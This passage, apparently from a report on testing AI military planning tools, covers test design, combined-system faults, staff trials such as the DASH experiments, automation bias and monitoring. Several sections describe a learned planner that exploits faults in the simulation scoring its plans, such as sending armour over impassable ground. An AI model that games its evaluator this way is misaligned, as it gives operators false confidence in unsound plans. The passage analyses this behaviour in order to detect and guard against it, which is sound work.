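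The shortage of evidence has proved much harder to fix. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver found in *Combat Modeling Issues* that debates about the next generation of models had too often been arguments over labels such as "Lanchester" and had not converged. The National Research Council observed in 2006 that analysts often ignore uncertainty about which model is right because it is so hard to assess. In *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, Davis (2010) was still urging modellers to include uncertainty and human factors from the outset, and admitted that this went against common practice in their organisations. After the Dupuy Institute raised the base-of-sand problem again in 2017, Alt, Morey and Larimer published an article that the Institute describes as partly a rebuttal. The official rules now require developers to document how strong their evidence is, but this doesn't add to the data available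 from real battles.

### Testing the learned component on unseen cases

In machine learning, "validation data" are the examples developers use to tune a model's settings during training. Good results on these data do not validate the model in the military sense. The Department of Defense's AI manual therefore requires a separate, independent test set, which testers withhold from the developers. The test set must share no examples with the other data and must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases.

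Using different examples for training and testing isn't enough for drone footage, since two frames taken a second apart are different examples but almost the same picture. Testers should hold back entire flights, districts and, if they can, a campaign from training. For a planning system, they should hold back types of terrain and enemy behaviour. Famous battles make poor tests for a language model. Its training data probably includes many accounts of Kursk, for example, so a good plan for that battle may come from those accounts.

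Testers should also report results separately for each condition. Suppose a bridge classifier is right on 950 of 1,000 test images, but on only 24 of the 40 that show snow. Its accuracy is 95% overall but 60% in snow. Staff planning a winter operation need the snow figure, even though 40 images give only a rough estimate.

Testers should examine the exact version that staff will use. According to the AI manual, training the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, so a good result for one doesn't automatically apply to the next.

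### Why valid parts can make an invalid whole

A classifier and a simulation can each pass their own tests and still produce errors when combined. Suppose the classifier's developers counted a bridge as passable if a lorry could cross it, while the simulation lets any vehicle use a passable bridge. The combined system could then send 60-tonne tanks across a bridge that can carry only 20 tonnes.

The simulation manual requires a check that accredited models with different assumptions don't produce wrong results when combined. It suggests that when data are scarce, testers may need to validate each part and all the connections between parts. *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics* (Loper and Sitterle, 2023) lists further faults that can arise when simulations are connected. Maps and coordinate systems may not match, clocks may run differently, and one program may treat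 a group of aircraft as a single object while another tracks each one. Technical standards solve some of these problems, but they are not enough when the same term means different things in two programs.

A second cause is that the planner changes which plans the simulation has to evaluate. Analysts often validate a simulation with plans that officers wrote, and officers avoid many foolish moves without thinking about it. A planner that searches for high scores may choose plans that exploit the simulation's faults, as the trained policy did when it sent armour over impassable ground. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fault affects one in 100 of the officers' plans but one in four of the planner's best plans. A test with 50 of the officers' plans would miss the fault about 60% of the time, while a test with 50 of the planner's best plans would almost certainly reveal it.

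Improving one part can even make the combined system worse. A new classifier might be better at telling sound bridges from broken ones but give probabilities that are too extreme, which could be enough to switch the convoy to the worse route.

### Designing the combined test

Testers can find where errors come from by comparing the planner alone, the simulation with human plans, and the two together. Plans made by officers without any simulation complete the set of comparisons. The following invented example gives the share of recommended plans that were unsound in each case, using the same scenarios.

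| Who wrote the plans | Without the simulation | With the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 12% | 3% |
| Learned planner | 20% | 9% |

The complete system recommends fewer unsound plans than officers working alone, 9% against 12%. A developer who published only that comparison could present it as a success for AI. The table shows that the improvement came from the simulation, and that officers who used the simulation without the planner recommended a third as many unsound plans as the complete system. The planner might still be worth having if it saved enough time, but that is a separate claim from reducing unsound plans.

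The simulation was also less effective with the planner's plans. It cut the odds that a plan was unsound by a factor of about 4.4 for officers' plans, but only 2.5 for the planner's. If it had worked as well on the planner's plans as on the officers', about 5% of the complete system's recommendations would have been unsound instead of 9%. The gap suggests that the planner and the simulation share errors, or that the planner's plans exploit flaws in the simulation.

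Someone must judge which plans were unsound without relying on the simulation under test. A panel of experienced officers can do this if they don't know who wrote each plan or how it scored. A second simulation, built by a different team, can also help. The AI manual calls comparing similar programs "differential testing" and treats disagreements as signs of a fault.

Planting faults avoids some of these disputes, because the testers know what is wrong. They might turn a battery into a decoy, remove an order during translation, halve the fuel consumption of one vehicle type or hide an ambush in an area that no sensor covers. For each fault, they record whether a bad plan reached the recommendation and which check, if any, caught it. They should also plant some faults in the map or intelligence estimate that the planner and the simulation share. The system will probably miss most of these,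 which will show the testers which facts a person has to check by other means.

Planted faults also give a rough idea of how many real ones remain. Suppose testers plant 50 faults and their checks find 40 of them, along with 12 faults that nobody planted. If the checks find 80% of both kinds, there were about 15 real faults, of which about three remain. This estimate is probably too low, since testers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

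People who had no part in building the system should supply the test scenarios. Some scenarios should fall outside the system's intended use, where the right response is to withhold a recommendation. After developers have fixed the failures, the same scenarios can show that the fixes work, but a fair test of the repaired system requires new ones.

*Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI* (Nagy, 2022) instead proposes that software that recommends courses of action learn first from professional wargames and then from operational tests of real equipment. Commanders would trust it only after a high share of its recommendations had succeeded. Nagy is right that such software should succeed in hard scenarios before anyone uses it in battle. But he also wants it to umpire the wargames. If its own rulings helped decide which recommendations succeeded, its success rate would not be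 independent evidence, so someone else should umpire any test that counts toward that rate.

### Accrediting the system

The accreditation authority then decides whether the evidence is good enough for the intended use. The US instruction requires a record of the version, the data and their dates, the tests and their results, the known limitations, and who made the decision. The effort should match the risk, so a tool that suggests routes for training exercises needs less evidence than one that compares attacks.

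The authority should accredit the combination as well as its parts. For the river crossing, it might approve version 3.2 of the planner with version 7 of the simulation and the current map, for operations of up to 48 hours in open country. It might exclude urban fighting because no live data exist for it. According to the simulation manual, missing live data may prevent accreditation for some conditions. Narrow accreditation is more useful to a staff than general approval, provided the software displays the limits when somebody starts to plan outside them.

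### Why real operations provide so little evidence

An army has no record of outcomes comparable to the thousands of loans a bank can use to check its forecasts. If a convoy takes route B and arrives safely, nobody finds out what would have happened on route A. The safe arrival also doesn't confirm an estimated 0.85 chance of success, since it is only about 1.4 times as likely if the true chance is 0.85 as if it is 0.60. Staff also never see the results of sound plans that the simulation rejected, because nobody carries them out.

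The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose testers want to know whether a system's recommended plans fail 5% or 10% of the time, compared with those of another system. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and they want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of trials they need for each system is

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)²

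where *p* and *q* are the two failure rates and *m* is their average. With 0.05 and 0.10, this gives about 435 trials for each system, or 870 altogether. An army that held ten suitable brigade exercises a year would need 87 years. With only 20 trials of each system, testers could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the other rate was above roughly 40%.

Testers need fewer scenarios if they give both systems the same ones. In the most favourable case, the worse system fails in every scenario where the better one fails, plus another 5% of scenarios. About 160 scenarios would then be enough, though each would need two trials. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but it can't show how either system would do in the real world. The simulation manual requires testers to do this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before they collect data. For planning software, its main value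 may be to stop developers from claiming too much after a dozen exercises.

The few real cases also become outdated. An enemy who learns that the software favours night crossings will watch the river at night. The best data on enemy weapons are often secret, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests. The Pentagon also protects validation reports that reveal weaknesses an adversary could exploit. Loper and Sitterle point out that a system that keeps learning may behave differently at different times, and that testing every possible state is infeasible.

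Retraining causes the same difficulty even when a model's parameters are fixed between updates. The AI manual requires test plans to specify when developers retrain a model and which tests they will repeat. If they retrain the planner every month, they can rerun a stored set of scenarios and planted faults overnight, but they can't repeat the exercises. They should therefore retrain rarely, keep the previous version available and run a fuller test if the recommended plans change substantially.

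Validation is stronger for the parts than for the combination because engineers can collect far more data on the parts. They can measure the fuel consumption of 435 lorries in a few weeks, but no army will observe that many brigade river crossings.

### Friction, judgement and the value of a ranking

Many officers would object that no amount of testing could fix such a simulation, because it leaves out what matters most. Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accidents, fatigue, fear and misunderstandings that make simple things difficult in war. Pincombe and colleagues also quote his view that it is an oversimplification to treat numerical superiority as the whole secret of war. Nagy cites the wargame designer Peter Perla, who argued that wargames with human players explore the "messy" questions that campaign analyses ignore. A simulation can include random breakdowns and lost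 messages, but it has no good rule for a tired colonel who sees that the plan has gone wrong and improvises a better one.

Modellers usually reply that a simulation can rank plans usefully without predicting what will happen, because friction that affects every plan equally does not change their order. This argument is good when friction affects the plans to a similar degree, the gap between their scores is large compared with the effects the model leaves out, and the simulation correctly represents the differences between them.

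The reply fails when one plan is much more complicated than the other. Suppose plan X succeeds in 90% of simulated runs but has 12 steps in which separate units must act together, while plan Y succeeds in 75% and has three. If friction gives each such step an independent 5% chance of ruining the operation, X's chance of success falls to 0.90 × 0.95¹², or 49%, and Y's to 0.75 × 0.95³, or 64%. These figures are invented, but a planner that searches for high scores in a simulation without friction is likely to favour intricate plans. Analysts can reduce this bias by including a rough value for friction and varying it, since leaving friction out amounts to assuming it is zero.

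Testers also need far fewer trials to check a simulation's ranking of plans than to check a failure rate. If the simulation picked the better plan in 80% of pairs, 20 pairs would give testers an 80% chance of showing that it did better than guesswork. However, one exercise doesn't prove which plan was better. If two similar units try plans with true chances of success of 0.85 and 0.60, only 43% of such pairs will end with one success and one failure, and the better plan will win about 79% of those. Even if the simulation always ranked the plans correctly, testers would need about 47 pairs, or 94 exercises, to get 20 pairs with one success and one failure. That is still a lot of work, but about a ninth of the 870 trials needed to tell the two failure rates apart.

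To decide whether to attack at all, the commander needs an estimate of the actual risk as well as a correct ranking of the plans. If the best of three plans still has a 40% chance of failure, waiting for another brigade may be wiser than carrying it out. The objection about friction is hardest to answer when it is applied to this estimate.

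## Testing the system with military staffs and monitoring it in use

Testing the software alone doesn't show how people will use it. A staff may ignore good advice, accept bad advice, or watch the display so closely that other work suffers. This last problem affected the CAE employees who investigated fewer threats with a language-model assistant than without one. Developers therefore need trials in which officers plan with and without the system.

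### What a trial has to measure

The most important result is the quality of the plan the staff choose. As in the validation tests, officers should judge it without knowing which staff had the system. Testers should first copy all the plans into one format, because layout and wording often show that a machine wrote a plan. They can also hand each chosen plan to a team of officers who play the enemy and try to defeat it.

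Testers should time the whole process, from when the data arrive until subordinate units have orders they can carry out. If they time only the drafting of plans, they miss the hours that people spend preparing data, waiting for simulation runs and correcting results. They should also count both the errors that the staff catch and the false alarms they raise, because an officer could catch every error by objecting to every recommendation.

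To find out whether officers reject bad advice, testers might leave a road closure off the software's map but mention it in a patrol report to the staff. They would then record whether anyone objects when the system recommends a plan that uses the closed road.

Testers can see how the advice changes decisions if the staff write down their own choice before they see the recommendation. Suppose, with invented figures, that staffs make 100 decisions and their first choice is sound in 70 of them. After seeing the recommendation, they replace an unsound plan with a sound one in 20 cases and a sound plan with an unsound one in eight, so they finish with 82 sound choices. If testers published only the rise from 70 to 82, nobody would know about the eight decisions that the advice made worse, or look for a common cause. However, people who have committed to a plan may defend it and so rely on the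 system less than they would in normal use. Testers can check for this by showing some staffs the recommendation at the start.

Few armies can spare many staffs for a trial, and a crossover design makes good use of a small number. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise et al., 2019) describes a crossover trial of SWAP, a prototype from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In February 2019, 52 final-year cadets from the Norwegian Military Academy worked in 17 groups of about three. Each group planned one battalion operation with SWAP and another by the traditional method of drawing on a map and moving pieces. About half of the groups used SWAP first. In this design, an unusually talented group improves the results for both methods, and practice helps both about equally. However, if cadets learn something from the simulation that improves their later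 manual plan, the two methods will appear more similar than they are.

SWAP suggests routes and vantage points, and simulates a plan the user has drawn. It doesn't propose whole plans, and Seehuus and colleagues describe no learned component, so their study covers officers using a simulation without a learned planner. The cadets generally liked SWAP and used its results in their briefings. In simulation, one group's plan lost more engineers than the alternatives. The group recommended keeping the engineers behind a squadron of other troops until they reached the minefields.

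That is the kind of correction a simulation should lead to, but the paper doesn't report whether plans made with SWAP were better. The researchers postponed their tests of how SWAP affected the cadets' thinking. They also told the cadets that the main objective was to try out SWAP and give feedback, even if their briefing suffered, so comparing the briefings would not have been a fair test of SWAP.

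Asking officers whether they like a tool can't replace comparing plans made with and without it. Officers may like a tool because it is quick and easy to use, and they never see what would have happened if they had planned without it. Self-reports were also a poor measure of whether explanations helped in the StarCraft experiment.

### Faster plans and better plans

The US Air Force has published much more striking figures from its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team provided AI tools that generated courses of action. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article by Henley, reports that 97%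 of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes, while the tools could produce plans in under a minute.

Henley doesn't say who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, or how many plans there were. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) attributes the evaluation only to the Air Force, so readers can't tell whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine.

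The combat scenario was simulated, but the organisers announced weather effects such as airfield closures themselves because of the simulation's limits. Neither article describes testing the proposed plans in a simulation. The 97% is apparently somebody's judgement rather than a success rate from simulation runs, so it doesn't show what a simulation layer would add.

The comparison also favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best tool against typical human performance. If seven tools each had a true rate of 80% and judges looked at 30 plans from each (invented figures), the best would score about 89% by luck. Luck alone can't explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the test conditions may explain more of it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them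 under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the company behind the best tool had standardised all the data and translated the written parts for its software. The published planning times don't appear to include that work.

A high share of viable plans doesn't guarantee a good choice either. If a staff drafts two plans, finds the flaw in one and carries out the other, only 50% of its plans are viable, but the one it uses is sound. A tool with a viability rate of 97% may still rank a bad plan first or offer many versions of one idea. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps to an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. If the other 12 took a total of 100 minutes (again an invented figure), cutting this step from 19 minutes to one would shorten the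 process by 15%.

The published figures describe only the machines' recommendations, but the Air Force had also set out to measure the decisions of people using them. Its request for proposals, posted on the tender site BidNet Direct, listed as measures how many decision opportunities the human-machine team would recognise or miss, how fast and accurate its decisions would be, and how confident the operator would feel. The list does not include whether operators reject bad advice, and an operator who felt confident about a bad plan would improve the result on confidence. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant whom Henley interviewed, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and described trusting the system more as a result. A staff trial would have to establish whether officers in a hurry find and fix the other 20%.

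In an earlier experiment in the series, software was much faster than people but no more accurate. In July 2025, software teams had two weeks to write programs that choose which weapons and supporting aircraft to use against a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Ohlund as reporting recommendations 16 times faster and 30 times as many solutions, with error rates "commensurate with human error". The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, by contrast, reports better accuracy in its headline. For one company, about 70% of recommendations were valid. Ohlund expected a single correction to raise that above 90%, but this is an estimate, not a test result.

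Battle managers sat beside the programmers during these 45-minute simulations, and some instructed them as the simulation ran. This is a good way to develop software, but in a trial, testers have to keep the version fixed and stop coaching the developers, or their results won't apply to any particular product.

Accounts of later experiments also concentrate on speed. After a two-week event in May 2026 that combined several tools, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way but that early trends showed significantly faster decision-making. The July 2026 experiment had a better design, because crews did baseline runs and then runs with the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software measured the process during each run and gave vendors and operators immediate feedback, but it gives no figures for the quality of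 the decisions. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* reports that researchers also studied the operators' workload. A lower workload is useful, but it can also result from operators no longer checking the recommendations.

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the Defense One website, advertises an e-book with results from Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit project at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. The 36% is the vendor's figure, and the page doesn't explain how it was measured. A buyer should ask which tasks the company timed, whether the staffs it compared had similar problems and experience, and whether their plans were as good, since a staff could save that much time by leaving out a war game.

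### Fitting simulation runs into the staff's day

The simulation can take up much of the time a staff hopes to save. SWAP ran at about seven times real time, and the cadets had two hours to plan. Even without a pause, a group could have simulated only 14 hours of operations. The cadets therefore couldn't simulate several plans and still finish their briefing, so they couldn't compare them properly this way. In the academy's normal course, groups spend 10 to 12 hours gaming one chosen plan in a real-time simulator. Seehuus and colleagues consider this approach useful for teaching but probably unsuitable for real operations.

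If a staff wants 100 runs of each of three plans for a 24-hour operation and can wait one hour, they need to simulate 7,200 hours of fighting in that hour. That would take a single computer running at 7,200 times real time, or 100 computers at 72 times real time each. By DARPA's figures, SCEPTER's simplified models are fast enough, but the staff would need that speed from a simulation detailed enough to reveal the flaws they are looking for.

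The cadets found it more sensible to draw the first few tasks, simulate them and then decide what to do next. They couldn't do this in SWAP because it returned every unit to its starting position and condition when they went back to planning. Most of their feedback also indicated that users need to know the limits of the simulation's models, so that they can tell when to rely on their own judgement.

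The US Naval War College had a similar problem with time on a much larger scale. In an article dated November 2026, Compton and colleagues describe Global 21, the largest wargame in the college's history, which had over 700 participants and ran for nine 20-hour days. A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped the adjudicators determine which ships each side had found and tracked. In the college's traditional games, adjudicators work out the results between turns, usually overnight. A detailed simulation takes longer than that to run, and sometimes people need to make decisions partway through.

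It also needs tactical details that commanders at that level don't normally specify. The college therefore had some players serve as "Battle Watch" officers, who made tactical decisions minute by minute within the orders that commanders had submitted. Analysts then had to separate these decisions from the commanders' own. Testers of a decision-support system would have to do the same, or they might credit a plan with a success that came from a watch officer improvising.

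Compton and colleagues warn that designers may fit the game to the technology. If a model takes an hour to run, they may set the length of a turn to match, or they may make players give orders in a form that the model accepts. A staff could similarly consider only plans that its simulation can run quickly. Global 21 also needed more computers, specialists and space, so a fair estimate of time saved should include the hours of the people who operate the simulation.

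The college also used AI, but to analyse the game rather than to propose plans. Compton and colleagues call these tools "super intelligence", although they include ordinary language models. Analysts gave game data to one system, MAGE, which helped identify key findings. They kept these findings separate from their own until they compared the two. This is good practice in any trial because it prevents the machine's answer from influencing the human one. The tools had difficulty recognising which player decisions mattered and combining information from different sources, and Compton and colleagues conclude that the tools can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data.

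### Relying on the system too much

*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) warns against adding technology to wargames without a clear purpose. It argues that players can question a human adjudicator who rules that an aircraft carrier has survived a missile attack, but often accept the same ruling from a model. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. Detailed charts and probabilities encourage it, even when they depend on speculative assumptions about a future war. Players may also try to "beat the machine" instead of thinking about the enemy.

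Human adjudicators have hidden assumptions too, and people can inspect a simulation's written rules when those rules are available and somebody has time to read them. But a staff in the middle of an operation usually has neither the rules nor the time. Compton and colleagues still recommend simulating likely engagements before a game to give adjudicators a range of outcomes, and using models to work out "who sees whom", which depends mostly on physics. Virtual Wizard did much the same job in Global 21.

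Officers who use one simulation every day will learn which plans it scores highly, and may start to propose those without meaning to. Their plans could then exploit the simulation's faults, much as the plans of a deep learning planner trained in it do.

Over-reliance may also increase as the software improves. If 2.7% of recommendations are unsound, as in the earlier example of a simulation that filters plans, an officer who reviews one a day will see an unsound one about every 37 days. Few people stay alert for that long. Suppose 8% of one version's recommendations are unsound and the staff reject half of those, so 4% of all recommendations are unsound but accepted. In the next version, only 5% are unsound, but the staff trust the system more and reject only a tenth of those, so the share that is unsound but accepted rises to 4.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why testers have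 to measure the staff and the software together.

Lack of time can have the same effect as too much trust. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the Air Force experiments, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". In the July 2025 experiment, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. A person reviewing one program's output in the same hour would have about three minutes per problem and less than 0.6 seconds per solution. The operator would still make the final decision, but only among the few solutions the software ranked highest.

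In its observations on the report it commissioned, the ICRC warns that users may be willing to examine a system's output but unable to do so, and may end up as a "rubber stamp". It adds that over-reliance is especially likely when the output matches what the user already expects. A commander who expects an artillery battery on a hill will probably not question a classifier that finds one there, even if the battery is a decoy.

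A few changes to the procedure could help, although they also need testing. The display could show the two best plans in random order and reveal the recommendation only after an officer has written down the main weakness of each. Officers could also check one important fact, such as the state of a bridge, against a source that the software didn't use. The ICRC calls for designs that let people cross-check outputs and give them enough time to think. In exercises, instructors can plant bad recommendations to keep officers alert and to measure how many the officers accept. They shouldn't do this in real operations, where somebody might carry one out.

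### Why legal judgements remain with people

The law of armed conflict requires a judgement before an attack about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The ICRC holds that humans must make this judgement. The law places its duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Only people can be held accountable for breaking it, so a commander can't transfer that responsibility to a program.

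A simulation might estimate that one plan would get a battalion across the river 20 minutes sooner than another but kill three more civilians. It has no rule for deciding whether the time saved justifies those deaths, because the answer depends on how much the time matters in that battle and on values that people have to defend. Using a fixed weight in the score would mean deciding this before knowing the circumstances, so the display should show expected civilian harm separately from the score.

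The ICRC doesn't object to using software to inform these decisions. Commanders have to consider information from all available sources, and some people argue that decision-support systems can help them do so and reduce the danger to civilians. But the ICRC thinks commanders are unlikely to meet this duty if they rely on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful. Whether the software helps therefore depends largely on whether officers consider its output alongside other sources.

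The ICRC notes that slowing down, sometimes called "tactical patience", is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. If software saves an hour, the staff can spend it checking who lives near the target, or they can attack an hour earlier. Either may be right, depending on the situation, so a trial should record how staffs use the time.

### A routine for monitoring

Once a staff begins to use the system in operations, somebody has to keep checking that it still works, which depends on a good log. For each recommendation, the software should record the starting situation, the source and age of each report, the classifier's scores, and the versions of the planner, simulation and map. It should also record the score weights, the assumptions about the enemy, the random numbers and the plans it rejected. The officer who decides should add what she chose, what she changed and why. Investigators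 can then reconstruct what she could have known, which matters because the ICRC expects these systems to make it harder to hold individuals to account.

Real operations produce too few outcomes to show whether the recommended plans are good, but staffs can check many smaller predictions. Suppose the simulation gives each convoy a range of arrival times that should contain the actual time in 80% of cases. If nine of 20 convoys arrive outside their ranges, the staff should be worried, because with accurate ranges at least that many would do so only about once in 100 times. However, if the staff repeated this check on new convoys every week for a year, they would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm.

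A running tally avoids this problem. The staff use it to judge whether the ranges contain 80% of arrivals, as promised, or only 55%. They start with a tally of 1. After each arrival inside its range, they multiply the tally by 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69. After each arrival outside, they multiply it by 0.45/0.20, or 2.25. If the tally reaches 20, they stop relying on the predictions. Four misses in a row at the start are enough, as are nine in the first 20 convoys. As with the betting method for robot trials described earlier, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how many convoys they check.

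That guarantee assumes that a miss for one convoy doesn't make a miss for the next more likely, so ten convoys delayed by one snowstorm should count as one case. A long run of good predictions also lowers the tally so far that it would take many misses to reveal a new fault. The staff should therefore restart the tally at 1 for each operation, although each restart brings its own 5% risk.

When a prediction fails, the log helps the staff find the cause. They can rerun the simulation with what they have since learned, such as the correct number of lorries or the real state of the road. If the new prediction matches what happened, the original data were wrong; otherwise, the fault may lie in the simulation's rules. The staff also have to enter any changes that commanders made to the plan during the operation, or they will mistake the effects of those changes for errors in the simulation.

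Officers should agree in advance on what would make them withdraw the system, because it is hard to give up a familiar tool in the middle of a battle. The following triggers are examples.

| What the staff find | What they do |
|---|---|
| The planner, simulation or map isn't the accredited version | Stop using recommendations until they have restored the right version |
| The operation moves outside the intended use, for example into a town | Plan by hand and use the simulation only to explore questions |
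| Reports on friendly units stop or become too old | Withhold any recommendation that depends on them |
| The tally of failed predictions reaches 20 | Stop using that type of prediction and look for the cause |
| The enemy seems to expect the recommended moves | Stop following the ranking and have officers write new plans |
| Officers accept too many planted errors in an exercise | Make them choose their own plan before they see the system's |

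One named officer should have the authority to withdraw the system without asking the company that sells it. The staff often won't need to stop using the whole system. If the fault is in the learned planner, they can still use the simulation to test plans that officers have written.

The developers should rerun the stored scenarios and planted faults from validation after every change, whether they retrain a network, add a new map, adjust a score weight or give a language model new instructions. If they change the display, they should also repeat a small test with officers, because a new layout can alter how often officers accept bad advice even when the recommendations stay the same. Officers also need regular practice in planning without the system, because withdrawing it is safe only if they can still do the work by hand.
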